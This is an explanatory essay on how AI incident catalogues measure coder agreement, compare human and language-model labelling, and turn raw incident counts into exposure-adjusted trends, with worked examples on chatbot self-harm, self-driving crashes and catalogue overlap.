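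Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That makes little sense for a severity scale, where 2 against 3 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 4. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a cost:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (total cost of the actual disagreements) / (total cost expected by chance)

In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a one-point disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a three-point disagreement has a penalty of 9.

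*Krippendorff's alpha* has a similar form:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if all the coders' labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In the first example these are 10% and about 18%, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, so it is more useful when five coders have each labelled only some of the cases.

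Researchers do not agree on what score is high enough. They often use the bands that Landis and Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), where 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. A score of 0.55 is therefore "moderate" in Landis and Koch's bands but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

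### What human coders have achieved

The MIT AI Risk Repository tested human coders in June 2026 as part of a pilot for its incident tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and classified them under the tracker's five taxonomies. They had the same instructions as the tracker's language model and were told to ignore anything they already knew about the incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of the harm.

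The severity score comes from 100 pairs of ratings, because the reviewers rated each incident for 10 types of harm. But ratings of one incident by the same two people aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence than ratings of 100 separate incidents. The low score may also be partly due to rare classes. A deepfake scam presumably does no environmental damage and destroys no infrastructure, so both reviewers would give it the lowest rating for most types of harm. They could agree on the great majority of ratings and still have a low kappa, as in the first example above.

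Even so, 0.31 is a poor score for a tracker that people use. The Repository reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have drawn on the tracker, which publishes severity ratings for every incident. If two experts with the same articles and instructions can't agree on how bad an incident was, a chart of average severity depends partly on who or what rated the incidents.

Coders seem to agree more on narrower questions. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for incidents relevant to specific questions about trends. Three people judged which incidents matched a question about injuries involving self-driving vehicles, and four did the same for a question about AI chatbots. The average pairwise kappa was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots.

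Mengesha and colleagues drew these incidents from groups that a language model had already classed as full matches, partial matches and non-matches, rather than at random from the whole database. Full matches are rare in the database. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, the model found only 14 from 2024 and 2025 together. Kappa tends to be higher when a sample has a more even mix of "yes" and "no", so the coders might score lower on incidents chosen at random. But partial matches are probably the hardest cases, and including extra ones would lower the score.

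Some taxonomies let coders attach as many tags as they like, which makes kappa awkward to use. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of tags that two coders share by the number that either of them used. If one coder tags an incident "privacy" and "money" and the other tags it "privacy" and "reputation", they share one tag out of three, which gives an index of 0.33. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used the index to test a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of the taxonomy's designers tagged five incidents, and the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71.

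Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement. The result is encouraging, but the index does not correct for agreement by chance, and five incidents is a tiny sample. The coders had also helped to write the definitions, and two of them had already revised the taxonomy after trying it on 16 incidents. People who had only the written instructions might agree less often. The coders disagreed most about the fields on harm, and two of them knew much less about classifying harm than the third. The three also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, since there is no standard way to decide.

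Insiders can agree much more closely. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check the labels, the researchers had 31 randomly chosen incidents, about six from each engineer, independently labelled again. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

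The paper reports raw agreement of about 90% and a kappa of 0.89, which are slightly inconsistent. If the 31 incidents were spread across the classes like the full 156, a kappa of 0.89 would mean 29 matches, or 94%. With 28 matches, which is closer to 90%, kappa would be about 0.83, which is still high.

Agreement should be higher with this taxonomy because it has only four classes, and its rulebook lists typical problems under each one, such as faulty machines under "infrastructure" and timeouts under "inference engine". The researchers also had logs, error codes and internal reports on what had gone wrong, while an editor of the AI Incident Database usually has newspaper articles. Part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may therefore come from this difference in evidence, and more training for coders would not remove that part.

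CSET's coders could supply a much larger test. For the second edition of its taxonomy, two annotators classify every incident independently, other people review their work, and CSET randomly selects some of the results for a further quality check, according to the AI Incident Database. This procedure is unusually careful, but the page that describes it doesn't give an agreement score, so readers can't tell whether the annotators usually agreed from the start or the reviewers had to settle a lot of disputes. The page is named after one annotator, "CSETv1_Annotator-1", which suggests that the database stores each person's labels separately. If so, somebody could calculate agreement scores without classifying any more incidents.

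Those scores would also help CSET find faults in the codebook. One question asks whether an incident was a test that developers carried out in operational conditions. Its definition tells coders to answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions, presumably because of a copying error. Two conscientious coders could easily give different answers, and CSET would notice the problem from a low kappa for that question.

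### A perfect score

The highest published score for an incident taxonomy is a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 AI failures into six classes by the part of the system that failed. A second coder labelled 20 of them using only the class definitions and incident descriptions, and chose the same class as Bajaj every time. They would have agreed on about 21% by chance.

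The coders agreed on all 20 incidents, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 20 incidents would be 0.86<sup>20</sup>, or about 5%. Kappa would still be about 0.82, so the small sample isn't the main reason for doubt.

A bigger concern is that the descriptions the second coder read may have suggested the class. Bajaj also wrote a simple program that assigns classes by looking for keywords in the titles and descriptions, and it matched Bajaj's labels for 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents and doesn't claim that the program would work on others, but takes the result as a sign that the boundaries between classes are sharp. It could equally mean that the descriptions already use the language of the classes. In one case, about a Waymo car, both coders chose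 the class for evaluation failures because the description named a gap in the evaluation as the cause. A coder who starts from newspaper articles has to work out the cause first, and people are most likely to disagree at that step.

The test also left out the sixth class, operational failures, because the sample covered only classes with real, public incidents. All six examples of operational failures are composites that Bajaj put together from anonymised company failures.

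The second coder, an engineer at Meta, wrote the paper that scores highest in Bajaj's table of how much of the subject earlier work covers. Bajaj discloses the connection and states that the two didn't discuss the taxonomy before the coding was finished. But even when they code independently, two specialists who write about the same problem may share assumptions that the definitions don't spell out. For example, both classed invented legal citations by their consequence, a legal risk, when they could have classed them by their cause, a fault in the model. Coding by a lawyer or journalist who had never met either of them would better test whether the definitions work on their own.

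### Language models as coders

The MIT tracker and the OECD's monitor both rely on language models, because people can't read thousands of reports quickly enough. A model that labels the same incident differently each time would be of little use, so the MIT AI Risk Repository ran eight models three times on each of its 10 incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. If a catalogue labelled its entries with Haiku and later reprocessed them, many labels would change without any new information about the incidents.

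A model can also be consistently wrong. Mylius built an early version of the tracker and describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). His spot checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the severity rating was one or two points away from the one a person would give, and a few were much further off. The differences were more common for harms that need interpretation than for quantified harms. Mylius advised readers to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative until somebody had studied its accuracy properly.

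The June 2026 pilot was a first attempt at that. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could match or exceed the agreement between the two reviewers (the "human baseline") on all five taxonomies. The comparison favours the model in several ways, which makes the result less impressive.

The two coders often disagreed about severity, so the baseline is a kappa of 0.31. A model that reaches it isn't necessarily good at rating severity.

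The pilot also measured people and models differently. It compared the reviewers with each other, but it compared each model with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussing their disagreements. Suppose the reviewers first agreed on 7 incidents out of 10, and then settled each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's label. The two reviewers would match the final labels on 8.5 incidents out of 10, on average. More generally, if two people agree on a share *a* of the cases, their average match with such a consensus is

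(1 + *a*) / 2

A model that matched the consensus on 7 out of 10 would "reach the human baseline" but still do worse than the average reviewer scored against the same consensus. Comparing their scores this way would favor the reviewers, because they helped decide that consensus. A better test would score the model against each reviewer's original labels, or compare how well the model and a third person who had no part in the consensus each match it.

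The most serious problem concerns the EU risk levels. With the original instructions, four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less often than expected by chance. The researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, especially where they had disagreed with the consensus, and to suggest clearer instructions. They tested its five clarifications separately and then together, and Opus 4.6 did best with all five.

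They made and tested these changes on the same 10 incidents. This is the overfitting Hitchcock and Sober warned about, and choosing the best of eight models on the same incidents makes it worse. The sample is so small that one incident changes a score by 10 percentage points, and a model that gets 7 out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The Repository acknowledges most of this. It calls the study a pilot, limits the claim about Opus 4.6 to the pilot sample, and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. But 10 incidents are too few to support its general conclusion that the models' accuracy is "comparable" to that of people. The pilot does provide good reasons to replace the Repository's current model and to keep checking the EU labels.

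Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one more coder and calculating its kappa with each human coder. An incident counted as a match only if it involved the right subject, such as a self-driving vehicle, and the right kind of harmful event.

| Question | Label | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
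| Self-driving vehicles | subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving vehicles | harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving vehicles | both match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| AI chatbots | harmful event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| AI chatbots | both match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the combined decision, the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but it was much worse than people at recognising harmful events involving self-driving vehicles. The instructions may explain this difference. Coders could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and the model was supposed to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If a person answered "false" and the model answered "indeterminate", they disagreed about the event but agreed that the incident wasn't a full match. The good combined score could therefore hide a lot of disagreement about what happened.

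One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot question (kappa = 1). Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels, and they don't rely on the result. They ran one model once, and they call the whole exercise a sanity check because it has too few coders to show that models and people code equally well.

The largest of these comparisons used company documents rather than incident reports. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, used a language model to find statements about AI risks in the documents, and people independently coded 500 of the passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The average Jaccard index for which of 24 risks a passage mentioned was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and 0.48 to 0.64 between two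 people.

This is good evidence that a model can do such work about as consistently as people can. The task is easier than classifying incidents, though, because the coder only has to decide what a short passage says. Incident coders often have to judge what caused an event from several incomplete articles. Saeri and colleagues also had a person check the model's evidence before they recorded that a company had acknowledged a risk. ChatGPT did worse on the security taxonomy, where its agreement with people was around 0.55, compared with 0.71 between people. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist human coders.

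A model can distort a catalogue's totals more than human coders would, even if it makes no more mistakes than a person. Different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large total, but a model that misreads "near miss" will probably misread it in every article. A catalogue coded by a single model can therefore have very consistent labels but badly wrong totals.

### Agreement and validity

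A label is *valid* if it captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement between coders limits how valid their labels can be. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 90 incidents out of 100, their average accuracy can't be higher than 95%. But it could be much lower, because they might both be wrong about many of the 90.

The rules that help coders agree can make this worse. In the Microsoft study, Ranganathan and colleagues had to choose one class for each failure with several causes, so they used whichever cause came first in the incident summary. That rule is easy to follow, which must have raised their kappa, but the first cause an engineer writes down isn't necessarily the most important one. Under CSET's second taxonomy, annotators count every reported injury equally, whether somebody lost a limb or scraped an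 elbow. They should find it easy to agree on the number, but it isn't a good measure of how badly people were hurt.

Psychiatrists have argued about this problem for decades, and their experience is relevant to any nosology of AI failures. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it tested the new definitions at 11 hospitals and clinics. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and each made a diagnosis. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported how well they agreed. Some of the results were:

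| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.61 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 |

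The figure for major depression drew a lot of attention because the diagnosis is one of the most common in psychiatry. It doesn't excuse the MIT reviewers' 0.31 for severity, because the clinicians had a harder task. A patient may feel different a week later, or mention something to one clinician and not the other. The MIT reviewers read identical reports, so none of their disagreement came from differences in the evidence.

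Agreement also varied between diagnoses. Clinicians agreed well about autism but no better than chance about mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, which the Association left out of the manual's main list of diagnoses. An average for the whole manual would have hidden this difference. Nobody has published comparable figures for the 32 machine disorders in *Psychopathia Machinalis*. Coders would probably agree well about some of them, such as making up false information, and less well about others, such as "Existential Anxiety".

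High kappas wouldn't have shown that the disorders were real, either. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013) that the manual got clinicians to use the same terms in the same way but lacked validity. He compared diagnosing by symptoms to classifying chest pain by what it feels like. Two doctors could agree that a patient has a sharp pain on the left side and still not know whether the cause is the heart. Similarly, two coders could agree that a chatbot "hallucinated" and still not know why it did.

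Aviation is a closer comparison, because its coders also work from accounts of failures. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels, each with more specific categories: what the crew did, the conditions that affected them, how others supervised them, and how the organisation was run. Wiegmann and Shappell, who devised HFACS, tested it on 119 commercial accidents and reported a kappa of 0.71 in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001).

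Other tests have had mixed results. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) describes a test, in an air traffic control unit, of the version of HFACS that the Australian Defence Force uses to classify the factors behind incidents. It found that coders agreed too little with each other, and even with their own earlier choices, for the scheme to be reliable. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Ergai and colleagues, 2016) reached a more favourable conclusion. In that study, 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes of industrial accidents after two days of training, and again two weeks later.

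Differences in the coders' tasks may explain part of the gap. Ergai and colleagues had already extracted the causes from the accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories, so their coders didn't have to decide which facts counted as causes, and no category was rare. A test of AI incidents that used tidy one-sentence descriptions, as Bajaj's did, would have the same advantage. The HFACS studies also suggest that a good score for one version of a taxonomy, used by one group, may not carry over to an adapted version in another organisation.

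Validity is a problem for HFACS too. Wiegmann and Shappell attributed relatively few of the accidents to supervisors or organisations. Managers may have been to blame less often than pilots, or the investigators may have concentrated on the cockpit and never asked about management. In the second case, coders who read the investigators' reports would agree that no manager was at fault, even if one was. Newspaper accounts of AI failures could produce the same false consensus, since a reporter can easily see what a chatbot said but not how its developer decided to release it.

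To test whether its labels are valid, a catalogue needs better evidence than the coders had, which court judgments, official investigations and companies' own reports sometimes provide. Coders could label the cause of the Toyooka bus crash as "known" or "potential" from the city's first notice, and the maintainers could compare the label with the cause investigators later find. After 50 such cases, readers would have some idea how often labels based on early news are correct. Most of the cases would be serious, because courts and investigators rarely look into minor failures.

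### Should coders agree at all?

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke think that agreement scores are the wrong test for some kinds of coding. In *One Size Fits All?* (2021), they defend a method in which a researcher reads interviews or other texts closely and develops themes from them. On their view, the researcher creates the themes rather than finding them already in the text, and her experience and assumptions are part of what makes the analysis good. If two people produce the same codes, it may only be because one trained the other to read the same way. Codes simple enough for everyone to agree on may also be too shallow to be interesting.

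Some work on AI incidents involves interpretation, and readers may differ. One reader of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might see faulty software, while another might see a government that had long treated poor families as suspects. If a codebook required them to agree, they would probably settle on a label like "algorithmic bias", which both would accept but find inadequate.

Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe argue in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) that researchers can measure agreement without believing that a text has only one correct reading. Measuring agreement makes coders explain their decisions, exposes vague definitions and gives outsiders some reason to trust the analysis. The score is partly a way to prompt discussion of the cases on which coders disagree.

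Braun and Clarke accept that measuring agreement makes sense for researchers who apply a fixed codebook and want consistent labels. They object only to imposing that standard on researchers doing other kinds of work.

Most catalogues do apply a fixed codebook and publish counts. Anyone who reports that 27% of incidents involved discrimination is assuming that another careful coder would have reached a similar figure. If the label depends on the coder's personal reading, the percentage depends on the coder as much as on the incidents. Researchers who publish such percentages therefore can't use Braun and Clarke's argument to avoid measuring agreement.

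The argument does hold for essays and case studies based on the catalogue. Richards, Benn and Zilka's account of how a New Jersey town responded to fake nude images of schoolgirls didn't depend on a second person choosing the same themes, because readers could judge it by going back to the articles. A catalogue can include such interpretations, signed by their authors, as long as it doesn't combine them into totals.

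### What a catalogue should report

A single kappa for a whole taxonomy isn't very informative. Besides what other people need to repeat the labelling, the maintainers should publish the following for each field that people are likely to count:

- a table of the coders' labels before any discussion, like the one for physical harm above
- raw agreement, along with kappa or alpha and its margin of error
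- how many cases the coders labelled and how somebody chose them
- who the coders were, and whether they helped to design the taxonomy or know the people who did
- which disagreements remained after discussion, and why

Researchers who use a language model to label cases should also report how often repeated runs gave the same label. They should compare the model's labels with those of individual people, using cases that nobody used to improve the instructions.

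The margin of error matters because kappa can be very imprecise for rare classes. An approximate standard error for *n* cases is

√[ *P*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>o</sub>) / ( *n*(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)² ) ]

In the first example, with 100 incidents and a kappa of 0.44, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77, so the coders' agreement could be barely better than chance or it could be good. With 400 incidents and the same pattern of labels, the interval would narrow to about 0.28 to 0.61. Labelling 400 incidents twice is a lot of work for a small team, so the maintainers could start with the two or three fields that other people chart most often.

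Maintainers also have to act on the results. If coders can't agree on a field, maintainers can clarify its definition, merge classes that people confuse, or keep the field for searching but stop publishing totals from it. Severity is an obvious field to change. A catalogue could replace a general score with facts that coders can look up, such as the number of deaths or the amount of money lost, and leave the field blank when no source gives a figure.

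## Comparing counts across catalogues and over time

Even if coders agreed on every label, a rising total could mean several things. AI systems might be failing more often, people might be using them more, or editors might be finding a larger share of the failures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. As an equation,

recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

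*Exposure* is how much opportunity for harm there was, for example the number of miles driven or conversations held.

Suppose a catalogue records 100 harmful chatbot conversations in one year and 200 in the next, while the total number of conversations grows from 1 million to 4 million.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 100 | 200 |
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million |
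| Recorded cases per million | 100 | 50 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 5% |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Actual harms per million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a chatbot's recorded harms doubled in a year while its use quadrupled, a newspaper could report that cases had doubled, and the developer could reply that the recorded rate had halved. Yet the chatbot would be as dangerous as before if the catalogue recorded 10% of the harms in the first year and only 5% in the second. That share could easily fall because journalists lose interest in a kind of failure once it is familiar, and it could also rise when a subject becomes fashionable.

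### The published trends

The most widely quoted annual figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number stayed under 100 until 2022.

These figures are good evidence that the public record of AI harm is growing. We can't use them to judge whether a typical AI system became more or less dangerous, because they don't include how much people were exposed to AI systems or what share of harms was recorded. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Atherton, the database's lead editor, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI.

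The editors' work also changes the totals. They added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026, some of them for older events. Atherton explained in a roundup for the AI Incident Database (2026) that he had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking services for incidents the database had missed. Anyone who recounts the 2025 incidents in a few years will therefore probably get more than 362. A fair comparison would count each year after the same delay, for example with a March 2025 snapshot for 2024 and a March 2026 snapshot for 2025.

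The total also combines rising and falling trends. Booth used MIT's tracker to separate them and found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. He also cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That is more than three times the number of incidents the database has ever recorded, but an editor could reasonably record all of the images as one incident.

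The OECD's monitor records almost as many incidents in a typical month as the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months, with a peak of 435 in January 2026.

The OECD also divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events, which corrects for the growth of AI news. The front page of *AIM*, the OECD's monitor, states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, describes the share as stable. The two statements may cover different periods, but neither is evidence that the share has risen.

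A falling share doesn't mean that AI is getting safer, either. Suppose journalists cover 300 incidents among 3,000 AI news events one month, and 450 among 6,000 a year later. The share falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the cause could be that companies launched more products. Dividing by AI news partly corrects for journalists' interest in AI, but not for exposure, because the number of stories about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

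The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes get a growing share of the coverage, some get a shrinking share, and others come and go. Because the shares add up to 100%, one theme can gain only if others lose. If a monitor had only two themes, and privacy stayed at 50 stories a month while deepfakes grew from 50 to 200, privacy's share would fall from 50% to 20%. The shares therefore show which AI harms the public hears about, but they are poor evidence of which harms are becoming rarer.

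### Asking a narrower question

No single measure of exposure suits every AI incident. Miles driven make sense for self-driving cars but not for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from a specific question instead of a catalogue's total. Their template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where:

- S is the *subject*, who or what is at risk
- O is the *opportunity*, what exposes the subject to the harm
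- R is the *risk event*, the harm to be counted
- T is the *timeframe*

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if there are none, asks experts for a plausible range. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded.

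If the experts can't agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a result in its own right. Otherwise, the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising |
| Mitigating | rising | falling |
| Concentrating | falling | rising |
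| Receding | falling | falling |

If either trend is too weak or uncertain to judge, the question is "unclassifiable". The names can mislead, because a harm can be labelled "mitigating" while the number of people it affects grows every year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example compares conversations between US users and chatbots in 2024 and 2025. An opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a risk event occurs when the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

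A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents in 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 in 2025. A single incident can involve many harms, so the model also estimated a range for the number of harms in each. The estimates totalled 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

The number of matching incidents grew sixfold, but the number of harms grew at least 5,000-fold. Of the 12 incidents in 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader stories. Two of the broader stories account for nearly all of the increase in harms. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

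Neither story gives a count of the harm in the question. Users who show signs of suicidal thoughts are part of the exposure, and they become cases of harm only if the chatbot responds badly. A persona isn't a conversation, so the total for 2025 adds together different things and isn't a safe minimum. Mengesha and colleagues call the database estimates unrepresentative but note that they point in the same direction as the main estimate. Under their own procedure, the analyst should abstain when either period has fewer than three matching incidents, so the database shouldn't have produced a trend.

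The OECD's monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broader stories, only one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. A chart of the raw matches would have shown an almost tenfold increase based on just four cases.

For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined public figures to estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

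The researchers used test results that OpenAI had also published to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly to about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these rates by the number of conversations each month gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations had tripled while the number of bad responses had grown by a factor of 1.7, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classified the trajectory as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 59% of the results were "mitigating", 32% "unclassifiable" and 10% "escalating".

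The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on fewer facts than it seems to. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure again cancels out most of the information about users. What remains is OpenAI's assessment of its own models on conversations it considered challenging. The researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, which is a big assumption because many of the best-known suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that tend to agree with them. The simulation also treats harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure, so its percentages don't mean much.

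Even so, this is much better than a chart of incident counts, because a critic who doubts that Character.AI improved as fast as ChatGPT can try a different rate and see whether the answer changes.

### Better data, and no data

The method works better for self-driving cars because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

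The 2025 mileage is the less reliable figure. The researchers estimated it from Waymo's announced milestones and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the higher share would reduce the industry's 2025 mileage to roughly 137 million and put the crash rate at about 7.5 per million miles. That is still lower than in 2024, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which share is right.

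They abstained on a question about data breaches at large financial firms from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Verizon, a telecoms company, counted 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms may only reflect changes in which organisations gave Verizon data, and in most cases nobody had recorded the firm's size. No source separated the attacks that used AI from the rest. Attackers also don't report their failed attempts, so there was no good measure of exposure.

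A catalogue that misses most cases can still measure growth correctly if it misses the same share in each period. If it misses 90% of cases in both years, its totals are far too low but its growth rate is right. Atherton's searches of Balkan news improved the database's coverage, but they also made its recent totals harder to compare with older ones.

### Why catalogues disagree

Catalogues can give very different totals even when none of them contains a mistake. Researchers in Beijing built RiskNet, one of the largest catalogues, from hundreds of millions of news articles. Software filters the articles and groups those about the same event (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *RiskNet*).

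| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | alleged harm or near harm | actual harm, plus hazards | groups of articles about one AI risk event |
| Who chooses the cases | human editors | software | software |
| Languages | mostly English | many | mostly English and Chinese |
| Start | launched in 2020, includes earlier events | first phase in 2023 | most news sources begin in 2022 or later |
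| Size | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) | 54,386 groups |

In spring 2026, the OECD monitor's total was about ten times as large as the AI Incident Database's, or about six times as large with hazards excluded. Some of the monitor's incidents are also too general for the AI Incident Database. One is a warning from police in Cyprus that scammers are using deepfakes, which doesn't identify a particular scam.

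The start dates of a catalogue's sources can create false trends. About two-thirds of the reports that RiskNet groups into events come from a collection of Chinese news that begins in October 2023. A chart of RiskNet's reports from 2022 onwards would probably jump at that point even if AI had caused the same amount of harm every month.

News coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning, even within one language. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language coverage from six countries. Indian and Israeli outlets wrote much less about socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four. In the United States, right-leaning outlets emphasised malicious use, while left-leaning ones emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. Two catalogues with identical rules could therefore record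 different mixes of AI harms because their editors read different newspapers, even if their coders agreed on every label.

### Finding the same event twice

It would help to know how many events the large catalogues share, but nobody seems to have published a figure for any two of them. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. Zhang and colleagues merged the duplicates between the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository when they built a test set, but don't say how many there were.

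Measuring the overlap is hard because two articles about the same event may share few words. RiskNet's software uses a language model to extract the main facts from each article, such as the people involved, the AI system, the cause and the result. It then searches for similar articles twice, first comparing full texts and then only the extracted facts, and keeps the 150 closest matches from each search. A second model, trained on articles that editors of the existing catalogues had already grouped by incident, estimates whether each pair of articles describes the same event.

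The last step is to turn matched pairs of articles into groups. Zhang and colleagues first tried a rule that if article A matches B, and B matches C, all three belong together. A few false matches linked unrelated events into a single group of more than 260,000 articles. They switched to a stricter rule, under which an article can join a group only if it matches every article already in it. The 264,776 articles then formed 54,386 groups, the largest of which contained 151 articles.

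The stricter rule instead splits some single events into several groups. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. If it splits events equally often in the full collection, RiskNet contains about 40,000 events, not 54,386. This estimate is rough because the test incidents came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while most of RiskNet's articles came from a Chinese collection. Any total from RiskNet depends heavily on the rule chosen for grouping articles, and so would any measurement of its overlap with another catalogue.

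### Estimating what nobody recorded

With a reliable measure of overlap, researchers could estimate how many cases both catalogues missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the lake's fish.

Suppose catalogue A has 200 cases, catalogue B has 150, and 60 cases are in both. Catalogue A has recorded 60 of B's 150 cases, or 40%. If A is equally good at finding all the other cases, its 200 cases are 40% of the total, which must be 500. In general,

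*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

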